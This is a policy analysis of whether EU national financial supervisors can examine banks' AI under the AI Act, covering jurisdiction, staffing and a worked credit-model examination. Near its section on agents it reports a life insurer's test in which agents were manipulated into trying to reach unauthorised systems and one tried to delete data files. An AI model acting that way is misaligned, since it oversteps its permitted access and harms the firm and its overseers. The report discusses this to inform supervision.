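# Do national financial supervisors have the technical capacity to oversee advanced AI?

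## Who supervises AI in European finance

A national financial supervisor is the authority that oversees a country's banks, insurers or securities markets. Germany has BaFin, Malta has the Malta Financial Services Authority, and the Netherlands splits the work between its central bank and a separate markets authority. These bodies license firms, read their accounts and risk reports, and send inspectors. They can also fine a firm or order it to change how it works. Until now they have mostly assessed whether a bank holds enough capital, whether an insurer can pay its claims, and whether a broker treats its clients fairly. As firms hand more decisions to artificial intelligence, the same authorities have to judge software too, and the EU's 2024 AI Act gives them a formal role in doing so.

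How well national financial supervisors can oversee advanced AI depends partly on what they are responsible for. The EU divides this oversight among national authorities, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission, and firm size does not determine the split in the way one might expect.

### What banks use AI for

The best figures cover large banks. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech he gave as a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reported that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, and that the share rises every year. The figure comes from an annual ECB data collection on innovative technologies. A bank with one fraud filter counts the same as one that has rebuilt its lending around machine learning, so the figure is a better guide to how many banks supervisors need to examine than to how much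 work each bank will require.

Credit scoring is the most important use legally. A model uses data such as income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and the bank uses the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what price. In fraud detection, a model flags transactions that do not fit a customer's usual pattern. Banks have decades of experience with statistical models, which Machado considered an asset. Generative AI, which produces text or code on request, is newer, and banks have mostly used it in IT operations, legal and document work such as contract reviews, and customer support.

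Generative AI also changes who knows how a bank's models work. A bank can let an inspector examine the workings of a scoring model it built itself, but often cannot do so with a rented general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, and that other companies build into their products). Machado noted that these systems tend to come from a few outside suppliers, run on cloud infrastructure, and rest on models that are not fully transparent to their users.

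ECB staff recently held workshops with banks that use AI for credit risk and fraud detection. Many of the banks considered themselves well equipped to manage the risks, but supervisors have been less comfortable. Machado described a recurring problem in which responsibility for AI is split among IT, data science, business and control teams, with no clear framework for who is accountable.

### Who supervises whom

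Which authority supervises a bank depends roughly on the bank's size. The ECB directly supervises the "significant" banks in participating countries, which are the euro-area states and any other EU country that opts in. A bank usually counts as significant if its total assets exceed €30 billion. But the ECB normally also supervises the three most significant banks in each participating country, however small they are, so it oversees the biggest banks in Estonia and Malta as well as Germany's. A joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff oversees each significant bank.

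National supervisors directly supervise the "less significant" banks. They set their own priorities for these banks, and the ECB publishes its priorities partly to help them do so. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* lists banks' AI-related strategies, governance and risk management as a medium to long-term focus. How far a national authority can give AI the same attention at smaller banks depends on whom it employs. In countries outside the banking union, such as Poland and Czechia, the national supervisor oversees both large and small banks.

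The main supervisor of an insurer, investment firm or fund manager is the authority of the country that licensed it, even when the firm uses that licence to serve customers across the EU, which is called passporting. These sectors have no counterpart to the ECB. Three EU bodies, the European Supervisory Authorities, coordinate the national authorities: the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. They write guidelines, draft technical standards and review how national authorities supervise. They do not supervise individual firms, with a few exceptions such as credit rating agencies, which ESMA supervises.

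None of these arrangements is specific to AI. "We do not supervise technologies," Machado said; the ECB supervises how banks apply them. Supervisors have therefore treated a bank's AI as a question of governance, model risk, or ICT (information and communication technology) risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks' dependence on outside technology suppliers.

### What the AI Act adds

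The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems in any industry according to what people use them for. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council signed the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026. This law, usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July.

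The AI Act's strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, most of which are listed in Annex III (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Two entries directly concern finance. One covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit scores, and the other covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. Models that score companies for loans or price car insurance are therefore not covered. The annex exempts fraud detection, and recital 58 in the Act's preamble exempts models that banks and insurers use to calculate their capital requirements. Generative AI is not listed by name, but it becomes high-risk when used for a listed purpose, such as evaluating a person's creditworthiness. A bank's recruitment software is also high-risk under a separate entry, but the financial supervisor does not oversee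 it by default because it has no direct connection with financial services.

Many banks score borrowers with logistic regression, a statistical formula with a small, fixed set of weights that anyone with the training can read. In the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), on the draft Omnibus, the ECB asked lawmakers to expressly exclude such models from the high-risk category, arguing that they are transparent, widely used and already heavily supervised. Parliament and Council left Annex III unchanged. The number of systems supervisors will have to check therefore still depends on how authorities interpret the Act's definition of an AI system.

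Duties under the Act depend on role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A bank that writes and runs its own scoring model is both. A bank that licenses a scoring system from a software house is normally only the deployer, and the software house carries the heavier duties, including assessing whether the system complies. For credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. A bank can also become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, such as having a chatbot assess loan applicants. The original supplier must then help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to change its system into a high-risk one, which suppliers of general-purpose tools have an obvious reason to do.

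Under Article 74 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, financial supervisors are the market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check AI systems against the Act) for high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions supply or use in direct connection with their financial services. A member state may name a different authority if it ensures coordination. The Commission's list of national contact points, *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, still marked some designations as pending in April 2026. Under recital 158, financial supervisors can include these checks in their existing procedures where appropriate.

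In its opinion of March 2026, the ECB said that its mandate is prudential supervision, meaning the soundness of banks, while market surveillance authorities assess conformity with the AI Act, identify breaches and enforce the rules. This division applies to all banks, including the significant ones that the ECB supervises directly. If the largest bank in Estonia scores borrowers with AI, the ECB supervises the bank, but an Estonian authority has to check the scoring system. European banking supervision otherwise relieves national supervisors of their biggest banks, but here it gives the least relief to the countries with the smallest supervisors.

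Prudential supervisors and market surveillance authorities also oversee closely linked models. Under EU capital rules, a bank that calculates its capital requirements with internal models must give those models an essential role in approving credit, which ties the exempt capital model to the high-risk scoring model. The ECB warned that a prudential supervisor reviewing the first and a market surveillance authority reviewing the second, probably at different times, might give conflicting guidance. It conceded that even good information exchange would not remove the root of the problem. The law does not secure good exchange either. National authorities that supervise banks should report to the ECB any findings from their AI Act work that may bear on its supervision. The ECB asked for an explicit legal basis to send information the other way, but the Omnibus left Article 74 unchanged.

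The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It also has sole authority over AI systems that a developer, or another company in the same group, builds on its own model. The exception is systems that financial institutions provide under Article 74, which national authorities supervise, along with deployers outside the developer's group. So if a bank uses an assistant sold by the company that trained the underlying model, the national authority can supervise the bank's use of it but not the product itself. If the authority suspects that the product breaks the Act, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office must say within four months whether it will take action.

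Article 70, in the same Commission text, requires member states to give their AI Act authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities need enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and knowledge of the relevant standards and law. Member states must review these needs every year. They also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on the authorities' finances and staff, including whether these were adequate, and must do so again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives, which may make recommendations.

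Article 70 makes broad demands but provides little accountability. It sets no minimum headcount or budget, has each government assess itself, and does not require the assessments to be published.

### When the rules apply

The Omnibus changed the calendar more than it changed the division of labour.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on prohibited practices |
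| 2 August 2025 | Article 70 and the other governance rules; rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including Article 74 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III high-risk systems, among them credit scoring and life and health insurance (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

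Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for postponing the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The first was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. The second reason, which bears directly on supervisors' capacity, was that member states had not finished setting up the bodies that were to enforce the rules.

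A scoring system that a bank lawfully puts into service before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This will keep supervisors' first caseload small, and it gives banks a reason to finish new systems before that date. Because banks retrain machine-learning models as their data change, supervisors will also have to make the awkward judgement of when retraining counts as a significant design change.

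### What technical capacity means

Technical capacity here means what a supervisor needs to examine AI without having to rely on what firms or developers say about it. It has five parts. Staff are the people with time to do the work. Skills are what those people know about AI and about the banking or insurance in which firms use it. Data means information on which firms use which systems, for what, and with what results. Tools are the software and computing power for running tests. Access means being able to examine the system, its documentation and the data behind it.

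The AI Act deals unevenly with staff, skills, tools, money and access. Article 70 covers staff and skills in some detail, but tools only under the general heading of technical resources and infrastructure. The money has to come from national budgets or from levies on firms. The provisions on access are the most generous. Under Article 74, providers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, so far as the authorities need it for their tasks, including through a remote technical connection where appropriate.

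Source code is harder to get. An authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. A supervisor without the people to run those tests will struggle to meet the last condition, so in practice its access to the code depends on its existing staff and skills.

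## What it takes to examine a bank's AI system

A hypothetical bank with €8 billion in assets lends to households in one member state. It is a less significant bank, so the national supervisor oversees it directly, and the same authority checks its credit scoring against the AI Act. Early in 2028 the bank replaces its scorecard with a machine-learning model that its own staff built. The model falls under the Act's high-risk rules, and the supervisor decides to examine it. An examiner at a real bank would need much the same things in much the same order.

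| Step | Skill | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that the system exists | Knowledge of how banks lend | Inventory of AI systems, supplier contracts | Ordinary power to request information |
| Classify it | Law, and enough statistics to recognise the type of model | Description of the model and its use | Interviews with developers and loan officers |
| Read its documentation | Credit-risk modelling | Training-data records, validation reports | Full technical documentation |
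| Test accuracy and drift | Statistics, programming | Past scores matched with repayments | Loan-level records |
| Test for unequal treatment | Statistics, discrimination law | Decisions by sex, age or other group | Applicant records, and ideally the model |
| Order a correction | Modelling, administrative law | Results before and after the change | Power to order changes and to retest |

### From the inventory to the documentation

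The supervisor normally starts by asking the bank for its inventory of AI systems. Machado described a recurring problem in which IT, data science and lending teams each look after part of a bank's AI. This can leave no team with a complete list, so the examiner compares the inventory with the risk department's register of models and with the bank's software contracts. A patient examiner without specialist AI training can do most of this work.

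Classifying a model takes some technical knowledge. The model in this example uses gradient boosting, which adds up several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. It learned its rules from data and it scores natural persons, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. A logistic regression would be harder to classify. In *AI’s impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), staff of the ECB and two national supervisors, noted that it was still unclear whether the Act treats that method as AI.

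An examiner reading the documentation mostly needs to notice what is missing. For example, the training data will usually cover only people the bank lent to, because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. A model fitted to those data may misjudge the kind of applicant the bank used to turn away. A credit modeller would look for a discussion of this problem, but a lawyer probably would not. In a consultation report of June 2026, the FSB (the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies) described a large bank that caught a similar fault itself. The bank's new machine-learning model for trading did not consistently beat the older non-AI model, and the training data did not represent the data the model would meet in use.

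### What an explanation is worth

The documentation will also contain explanations of the model's decisions. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) distinguish interpretable models from explainable ones in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings, and explainable if a person can give reasons for its output, even without following the workings. A short decision tree is both. Nobody can follow several hundred trees added together, so banks explain the outputs of such models after the models produce them.

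One common technique, SHAP, divides a single prediction among the input variables. Suppose the model predicts a 5% risk of default for the average applicant and 11% for a particular one. Given only her income, the prediction would be 7%, and given only her debts, 8%. If income comes first, it adds 2 points and debts then add 4. If debts come first, they add 3 points and income then adds 3. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so it assigns 2.5 points to income and 3.5 to debts, which add up to the 6-point difference. Its weakness is that the model cannot run on income alone, so the technique has to fill in a value for debts. Because income and debts tend to go together, the result depends on how it does so.

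Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several limits of explanation techniques. An explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its decision, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Researchers have no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. People can also manipulate a model so that misleading explanations look plausible, which matters in supervision because the bank supplies the explanation and has an interest in how it reads. A supervisor can guard against this by having its own staff run the techniques on the model. Project Noor, which the FSB described, is building a prototype for that purpose with authorities from Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia.

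The BIS paper treats explainability as a matter of degree. It would let firms use some complex models that fall short of the standard, provided they perform clearly better than simpler ones and the firm has safeguards such as frequent repeat testing and automatic cut-offs. This seems sensible, but someone then has to judge whether the performance is really better. The paper concludes that supervisors will have to train staff to understand firms' explanations, which it calls "no trivial task", since even interpretable models can be hard to understand.

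### Accuracy and drift

One measure of a credit score's accuracy is how well it ranks borrowers by risk. This is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. On Taiwanese credit data, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reported an AUC of 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for gradient boosting. On a second dataset the two were much closer, at 0.854 and 0.873. An examiner can reasonably ask the bank how much its own AUC improved, and whether the gain justifies a model that is harder to explain.

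The other sense is calibration, or whether about 5% of the borrowers the model rates at a 5% risk actually default. On that second dataset, recalibrating the logistic regression left its AUC at 0.854 but cut its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.158 to 0.088. A bank that reports only the AUC has therefore not shown that its estimates are good enough to price loans.

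To check either, the examiner needs the scores the bank gave at the time and the repayments that followed. Bad loans can take a year or more to show, so examiners also look for drift in the applicants. A common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of applicants in each score band now (a) with the share when the bank built the model (e), and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over the bands. If five bands each held 20% of applicants and now hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the index is about 0.135. By convention, analysts look into values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a serious shift. The calculation fits in a spreadsheet, but it only detects a change in the applicants, and examiners still need repayment data to tell whether the scores are now wrong.

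### Unequal treatment

Suppose the bank approves 60% of applications from men and 55% of those from women. Some difference will appear by chance even if the model treats everyone alike, so the examiner needs enough applications to tell a real gap from noise. The number needed in each group is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average approval rate and d is the gap to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real gap of size d. Here p is 0.575, so p(1 − p) is about 0.244, d² is 0.0025, and n comes to about 1,530 applicants in each group. For approval rates of 60% and 58%, n is about 9,500. The gap enters the formula squared, so small gaps are very expensive to find.

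If the example bank receives 30,000 applications a year, half of them from women, one year's records are enough for either test. A small lender might receive 2,000 applications a year, 200 of them from people over 65. The 1,800 other applicants help a little, because the examiner can estimate their approval rate more precisely, but the small number of older applicants still limits how small a difference the tests can detect.

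| Approval rates | Needed per group, equal groups | Needed in the smaller group if the other is nine times as large | Time for the small lender to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 390 | 215 | about 1 year |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 850 | about 4 years |
| 60% and 58% | 9,500 | 5,300 | about 26 years |

With one year of records, the small lender's test would detect a real five-point gap only about 28% of the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence that no gap exists. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) identifies a range of group sizes too small for a test to detect discrimination, whatever gap appears in the data.

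Collecting several years of decisions is of limited help because the lender has probably changed its model during that time. An examiner with access to the model can avoid this problem by running the current version on old applications, but the shortage of older applicants remains. If ten small lenders rent the same scoring software, the supervisor, unlike any one of the lenders, can pool their records, provided it accounts for differences in their lending policies.

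A supervisor may prefer to act only when a gap exceeds some tolerance, say five points, and testing for that takes even more data. *ZK-SR117* (2026) calculated that such a test would catch a true gap of seven points 12.8% of the time with a sample of 1,024 and 88.7% of the time with a sample of 32,768.

A gap in approval rates does not establish discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debts. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) therefore sorted mortgage applicants into five clusters with similar finances and compared approval rates within each. The audit flagged 10 of 45 comparisons, all involving race, because one group's approval rate was less than 80% of the other's. In one cluster, lenders turned down 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of White applicants. The example bank would pass this test, since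 55% is about 92% of 60%, so the supervisor should choose its threshold before it sees the results. Clustering also makes the groups smaller. To find a five-point gap within each of five clusters, the examiner would need 1,530 women in every cluster.

Much also depends on what data the bank hands over. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who see only final decisions from those who see scores or the model's raw outputs. Scores can carry more information about each applicant, but a gap in average scores is not the same as a gap in approvals, which is what applicants experience. Partial samples are also risky. In *Access Denied* (2025), which used a dataset of 66,525 records, an auditor with a 30% sample measured an approval gap within the full data's margin of error only 59% of the time, and an auditor with a 3% sample did so 19% of the time.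 EU banks know their customers' age and sex but do not usually record ethnicity, which data-protection law specially protects, so examiners often cannot test for ethnic gaps at all.

Even with complete data, a borderline verdict may change when the test is rerun. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested whether pass-fail fairness verdicts change when the same model runs under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 verdicts that were already within the margin of error changed, and none of the other 43 did. A bank's lawyers could use this to contest a borderline verdict, so a supervisor needs someone on staff who already knows about it.

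### Ordering a correction

Suppose the gap is real, and the examiner traces it to a variable for part-time work. Ordering the bank to delete the variable may not close the gap, because the model may be able to reconstruct much of that variable's information from income and occupation. Deleting it will also make the scores less accurate if part-time work helps predict default. The bank will propose its own fix and supply supporting figures, which a supervisor that cannot rerun the model has to take on trust. Checking the fix can also take more data than finding the fault did, because confirming that the remaining gap is at most two points requires samples about as large as those in the last row of the table.

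### What the ECB examined in 2025

The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describes how the ECB looked at AI in large banks, but it covers only the early part of such an examination. In the 2025 workshops that Machado described, ECB staff and national supervisors met 13 banks headquartered in nine countries, chosen from those that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. The ten that used AI for credit scoring made up about 67% of the significant banks with such systems in production, which implies only about 15 in all.

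The workshops were remote or hybrid meetings of three to four hours each, held between May and August. The banks received questions beforehand. Supervisors had no other contact with them as part of the exercise and planned no follow-up with individual banks. The ECB describes the results as the banks' own information, not a supervisory assessment. The format did not allow supervisors to test models or look at loan records.

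The supervisors mostly learned about how the banks were organised. Nine of the 13 banks managed AI risk entirely within their existing risk-management function, and about half had set up dedicated AI policies or committees. Six banks called their credit-scoring systems fully explainable and three called theirs partly explainable, but the banks disagreed on what explainability meant. They also disagreed on human oversight, and for some, keeping a human in the loop meant only that someone would explain a decision if the customer asked. Only a few had adapted their data standards to AI, a step Singh and colleagues called critical because poor data lead to unreliable results. Singh and colleagues also warned against generalising from such a small sample.

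On-site inspections go deeper, and in 2025 ECB Banking Supervision carried them out for the fourth year running. They assessed banks' digital strategies, how well banks executed them, and the technology behind them, including AI. Singh and colleagues reported a recurring finding that banks struggle to measure the financial effect of their digital projects. This is a useful criticism of management, but supervisors learn little from it about how any model treats borrowers. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February on further ECB workshops, which again covered business models, governance and risk management.

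### When the system is a language model or an agent

None of the banks in the 2025 workshops used generative AI to score credit, citing development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. But banks do use it for customer support and document work. A system that summarises an applicant's file for a loan officer can influence the lending decision without producing a score.

Tests that suit a scoring model work less well on a language model. A language model draws each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. The FSB also noted that a small change in the wording of a prompt can change the output significantly. An examiner therefore has to run each case several times. Ten runs for each applicant in two groups of 1,530 would make 30,600 runs, before any variation in the wording. The bank also has to store what the system told each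 customer, because a rerun may not reproduce it.

The supplier of a rented language model can also update it without the bank doing anything, so a test result applies only to the version the examiner tested. All 13 workshop banks, by contrast, kept their models fixed after deployment. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules on model changes are unclear about what counts as a change in an AI model, and that suppliers may refuse, for commercial reasons, to explain how their models work. They cite a 2024 survey by UK authorities in which half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

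Explanations become less reliable as well. Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this reasoning, however plausible, may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. When an older risk model fails, staff can trace the fault to a component and fix it. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, by a former chief regulator, argues that they cannot do this with a language model, so governance should focus on outcomes that people can act on.

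An agent is harder still to examine, because it acts through several tools. It might collect an applicant's bank statements, query a credit bureau, calculate what she can afford, check the lending policy and draft the decision. If each of the five steps goes right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will go right only about 90% of the time. An examiner who looks only at final decisions could also miss an agent that reached the right answer by improper means. The FSB says that a bank must judge whether an agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it achieved its goal, and that logs of its activity can help. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one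 agent tried to delete data files.

Banks usually rely on human review to control their AI systems. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that this control was under strain as AI systems moved into core processes. The law firm Freshfields notes that the FSB has identified six forms of human oversight, beginning with a person who approves every decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that overall accountability matters more than a person checking each output.

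### Can supervisors judge governance alone?

Many European supervisors would say that this list of tests is based on a misunderstanding of their job. They see supervision as technology-neutral, meaning that a supervisor judges the bank's risks and how the bank controls them, whatever tools it uses. Cometa, an officer on secondment, wrote in slides giving his personal views, "Supervisors do not deal with algorithms, but with the banking activity" (*FinTech and Traditional Banks*, 2026). A loan made through an app should carry the same safeguards as one made in a branch. Capital requirements follow the underlying risk, whether the bank uses spreadsheets or neural networks. The bank cannot pass its responsibility to a supplier or an algorithm.

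An advantage of this view is that it keeps the duty to understand a model with the people who chose it and profit from it. It also spares supervisors from rewriting their expectations for each new technology, and a small authority can apply it without hiring a large team of engineers. US regulators have found neutrality harder to maintain. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on model risk because both were novel and changing fast, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reported. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* stresses that banks' general risk-management duties still apply.

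The governance approach works fairly well for the early steps at the hypothetical bank. An examiner who asks who owns the model, who approved it and who may switch it off will probably find the system and learn its purpose. Classification is mostly a legal question. A governance review of the documentation can establish that an independent team validated the model, but judging the quality of that validation takes a modeller. Judging the model's accuracy also takes one. If the bank has a competent validation team, the supervisor can reasonably check that team's work instead of repeating all of it.

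The approach is not enough to test for unequal treatment. A bank can have a committee, a policy and a chief AI officer and still approve too few women, and nobody will know until someone compares the decisions. Cometa's own slides call for a focus on credit outcomes and for regular bias checks. Even if the bank runs those checks and the supervisor only makes sure that it does, as a defender of neutrality might propose, the supervisor still has to recognise a bad check. The small lender could truthfully report that it tested for a gap and found none, and an examiner who did not know the sample-size formula would have no reason to object. Recognising that problem requires one competent statistician and the number of applicants in each group. Proving that a gap exists, or that a correction has worked, requires access to the records and often to the model.

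Machado, who defends neutrality, has also said that banks cannot address the qualitative changes AI brings simply by expanding their existing governance and control frameworks. A good record with older models is therefore not enough to show that a bank controls its AI. The ECB can also hold to neutrality more easily than the national authorities, because it does not check compliance with the AI Act. National supervisors that do must check the system itself against requirements on matters such as accuracy and training data, which apply precisely because the bank uses AI.

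## Staff and expertise at the supervisors

To examine the hypothetical bank's scoring model, a supervisor would need a credit modeller, a statistician who can program, and a lawyer who knows discrimination law. There appears to be no public count of such staff at Europe's financial supervisors. The best substitutes are two EU reviews of how banking supervisors handle technology risk, some staffing and budget figures from the ECB and Germany, and a German estimate of how much work the AI Act will create. These sources suggest that supervisors are adding technical staff, but that specialists are hard to hire and the DORA rules on technology risk have driven much of the recent growth.

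### The 2022 peer review

Supervisors have long counted their technical staff under ICT risk. EBA guidelines in force since 2018 cover how banking supervisors assess this risk in the SREP, the regular review in which they score each bank's risks and decide how much extra capital it should hold. The EBA examined this work in its *Report on the peer review on ICT risk assessment under the SREP* (2022).

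A committee of four people from the supervisors and three from the EBA sent a questionnaire to 31 authorities, made up of the ECB and every national banking supervisor in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The authorities assessed themselves, and their answers mostly covered 2021. The committee checked the answers for consistency and asked follow-up questions. Supervisors of insurers and securities markets did not take part.

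The EBA concluded that supervisors had largely applied the guidelines, and it found no significant concerns. But most authorities named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, and 11 of the 31 called their resources inadequate. Every authority that wanted more resources needed ICT specialists, often in security, business continuity, outsourcing or emerging risks. Six authorities had assessed ICT risk at fewer than half of their banks over 2020 and 2021, although the pandemic disrupted supervision in those years. Eighteen had trouble judging which of a bank's systems were critical, and gave a shortage of specialists as one reason.

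These findings are compatible because the EBA mostly asked whether authorities had adopted a method and how many banks they had used it on. An authority with a sound manual and too few people to apply it in depth could still do well. The EBA considered the reported coverage high given how many authorities lacked specialists.

The EBA recommended that supervisors build up expertise, for example through training curricula, mentoring and putting generalists on ICT inspections. It also recommended comparing banks with one another to find outliers and making more use of tools such as self-assessment questionnaires. Questionnaires let a few specialists cover many small banks, but the supervisor then starts from the bank's own account. The EBA expected banks' answers to become more realistic as supervisors challenged them, which also requires staff who can tell when an answer is wrong.

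Training was already common but fairly light. Of the 23 authorities that trained their general staff in ICT, ten had a curriculum. In 2021 they held seven sessions on average and trained 92 supervisors. That may be enough to teach a generalist what to ask a bank about its systems, but rerunning a credit model would take much more training.

### The 2026 follow-up

The EBA's rules call for a follow-up two years after a peer review, but its *Peer review follow-up report on ICT risk assessment under the SREP* came out in February 2026, more than three years after the review. DORA had applied for a year by then, and supervisors were still adjusting to it. The EBA therefore took what it called a pragmatic approach and followed up on its recommendations, including the one on expertise, using information it had already gathered through routine monitoring.

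The European Banking Authority (EBA) sent new questions only to the five authorities that had reported gaps on two of the 2022 benchmarks, neither of which concerned staff. Hungary still had no dedicated method for assessing ICT risk. Bulgaria still did not use the EBA's list of ICT risk types and planned to start in 2026. France had fully adopted the list, while Sweden and Liechtenstein had broadly adopted it.

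The EBA found that expertise had improved notably. Authorities had set up or enlarged ICT teams and DORA units, recruited specialists in areas such as threat-led penetration testing (in which testers attack a bank's live systems as real criminals would), and trained generalists. More than 2,000 supervisors had attended courses at an EU academy for digital finance. Even so, the EBA described resourcing and specialised ICT skills as still "undergoing improvement" and said that authorities needed to do more to sustain their capacity.

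The growth in capacity is believable, since DORA gave supervisors new duties with a fixed start date and the ECB's accounts also show money going to them. How much capacity grew is unknown. The EBA did not ask the 11 authorities that had called their resources inadequate whether they still thought so, and it published no staff numbers for any country. Much of its evidence came from the authorities themselves, as in most peer reviews, and three of the six committee members worked for supervisors under review (the ECB and the central banks of Spain and Italy). The EBA suggested that authorities adopt performance metrics and review their ICT capacity every year. If they had already done so and shared the results, the follow-up could have reported how much capacity had grown.

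### Cyber specialists and model specialists

Both reviews measure ICT skills, which overlap only partly with the skills needed to examine AI. ICT specialists check whether a bank's systems keep running, resist attack and survive the failure of a supplier. A penetration tester could show that an outsider can steal the bank's scoring model, but would not usually know whether a five-point gap in approval rates is real or due to chance. The overlap is larger for AI agents. If people can manipulate an agent into opening systems it should not access, as happened in testing at the life insurer described earlier, a security specialist is probably the right person to investigate.

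An ICT count also leaves out some of the most useful people, such as the modellers supervisors employ to check the internal models that some banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Kilian (2026) argued in a statement to the Bundestag in March that BaFin already has practical experience with AI components in credit-risk models. BaFin's risk-management rules require banks to validate such models, so in Kilian's view BaFin will have to adapt its examination practice but not build one from scratch.

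That is a good argument for accuracy, since a modeller who has spent years checking predictions of default can do the same for a credit score. Experience with capital models helps less in testing for unequal treatment, because prudential supervisors want to know whether a model predicts losses, and a model can do that well while turning away too many women.

The 2022 answers are also old, since they describe 2021 and the EBA published them six weeks before the release of ChatGPT. An authority that considered its technical staff adequate then was probably not thinking about language models.

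### Staff at the ECB and in Germany

The ECB hired 22 people from outside for longer-term supervisory posts in 2025, according to its annual report on supervision (ECB, 2026). It advertises most vacancies internally first, apart from entry-level ones, so outside recruitment brings in few new specialists each year. The ECB did not say how many of the 22 work on AI.

The ECB's staff costs directly tied to supervision rose by €30.4 million in 2025, mainly because of posts for stress tests, for DORA, and for inspections and model investigations that consultants used to carry out. The posts for model investigations are the most relevant to AI, because they bring in-house some of the skills needed to examine it. The ECB still spent €37.1 million on consultants for its core supervisory tasks, €5 million less than in 2024. Its training in 2025 concentrated on IT outsourcing, IT security, cyber risk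 and DORA, where it judged itself less well prepared. It also offers supervisors a digital learning path that includes AI.

The German government has estimated how much work the AI Act will bring to its financial supervisor, BaFin. Its bill to implement the Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), went to parliament in March 2026 with a costing for each authority. The bill puts BaFin's market surveillance at 1,879,980 minutes of work a year, at a cost of €2.1 million. Elsewhere it counts 480,000 minutes as five posts, or 1,600 hours each, which makes BaFin's share about 20 posts. That is roughly one in 150 of its staff, which BaFin (2025) gave as just under 3,000 in 2024.

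Those 20 people would cover banks, insurers, payment firms, crypto companies and pension funds, including the banks that the ECB supervises directly. If a full examination of one credit-scoring system took four people six weeks, or 960 hours, BaFin's 31,333 hours would be enough for about 32 examinations a year. The real number would be lower, because the government expects these hours to also cover document reviews, requests for information, investigations and checks on corrective measures.

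Whether that is enough depends on the caseload. The ECB's 2025 workshops implied that only about 15 significant banks across all the countries it covers had AI credit scoring in production. If the German caseload is similarly modest, 20 well-chosen people could examine the most important systems every few years. If authorities decide that logistic regression counts as AI, many more lenders would fall under the rules, and BaFin could only sample them.

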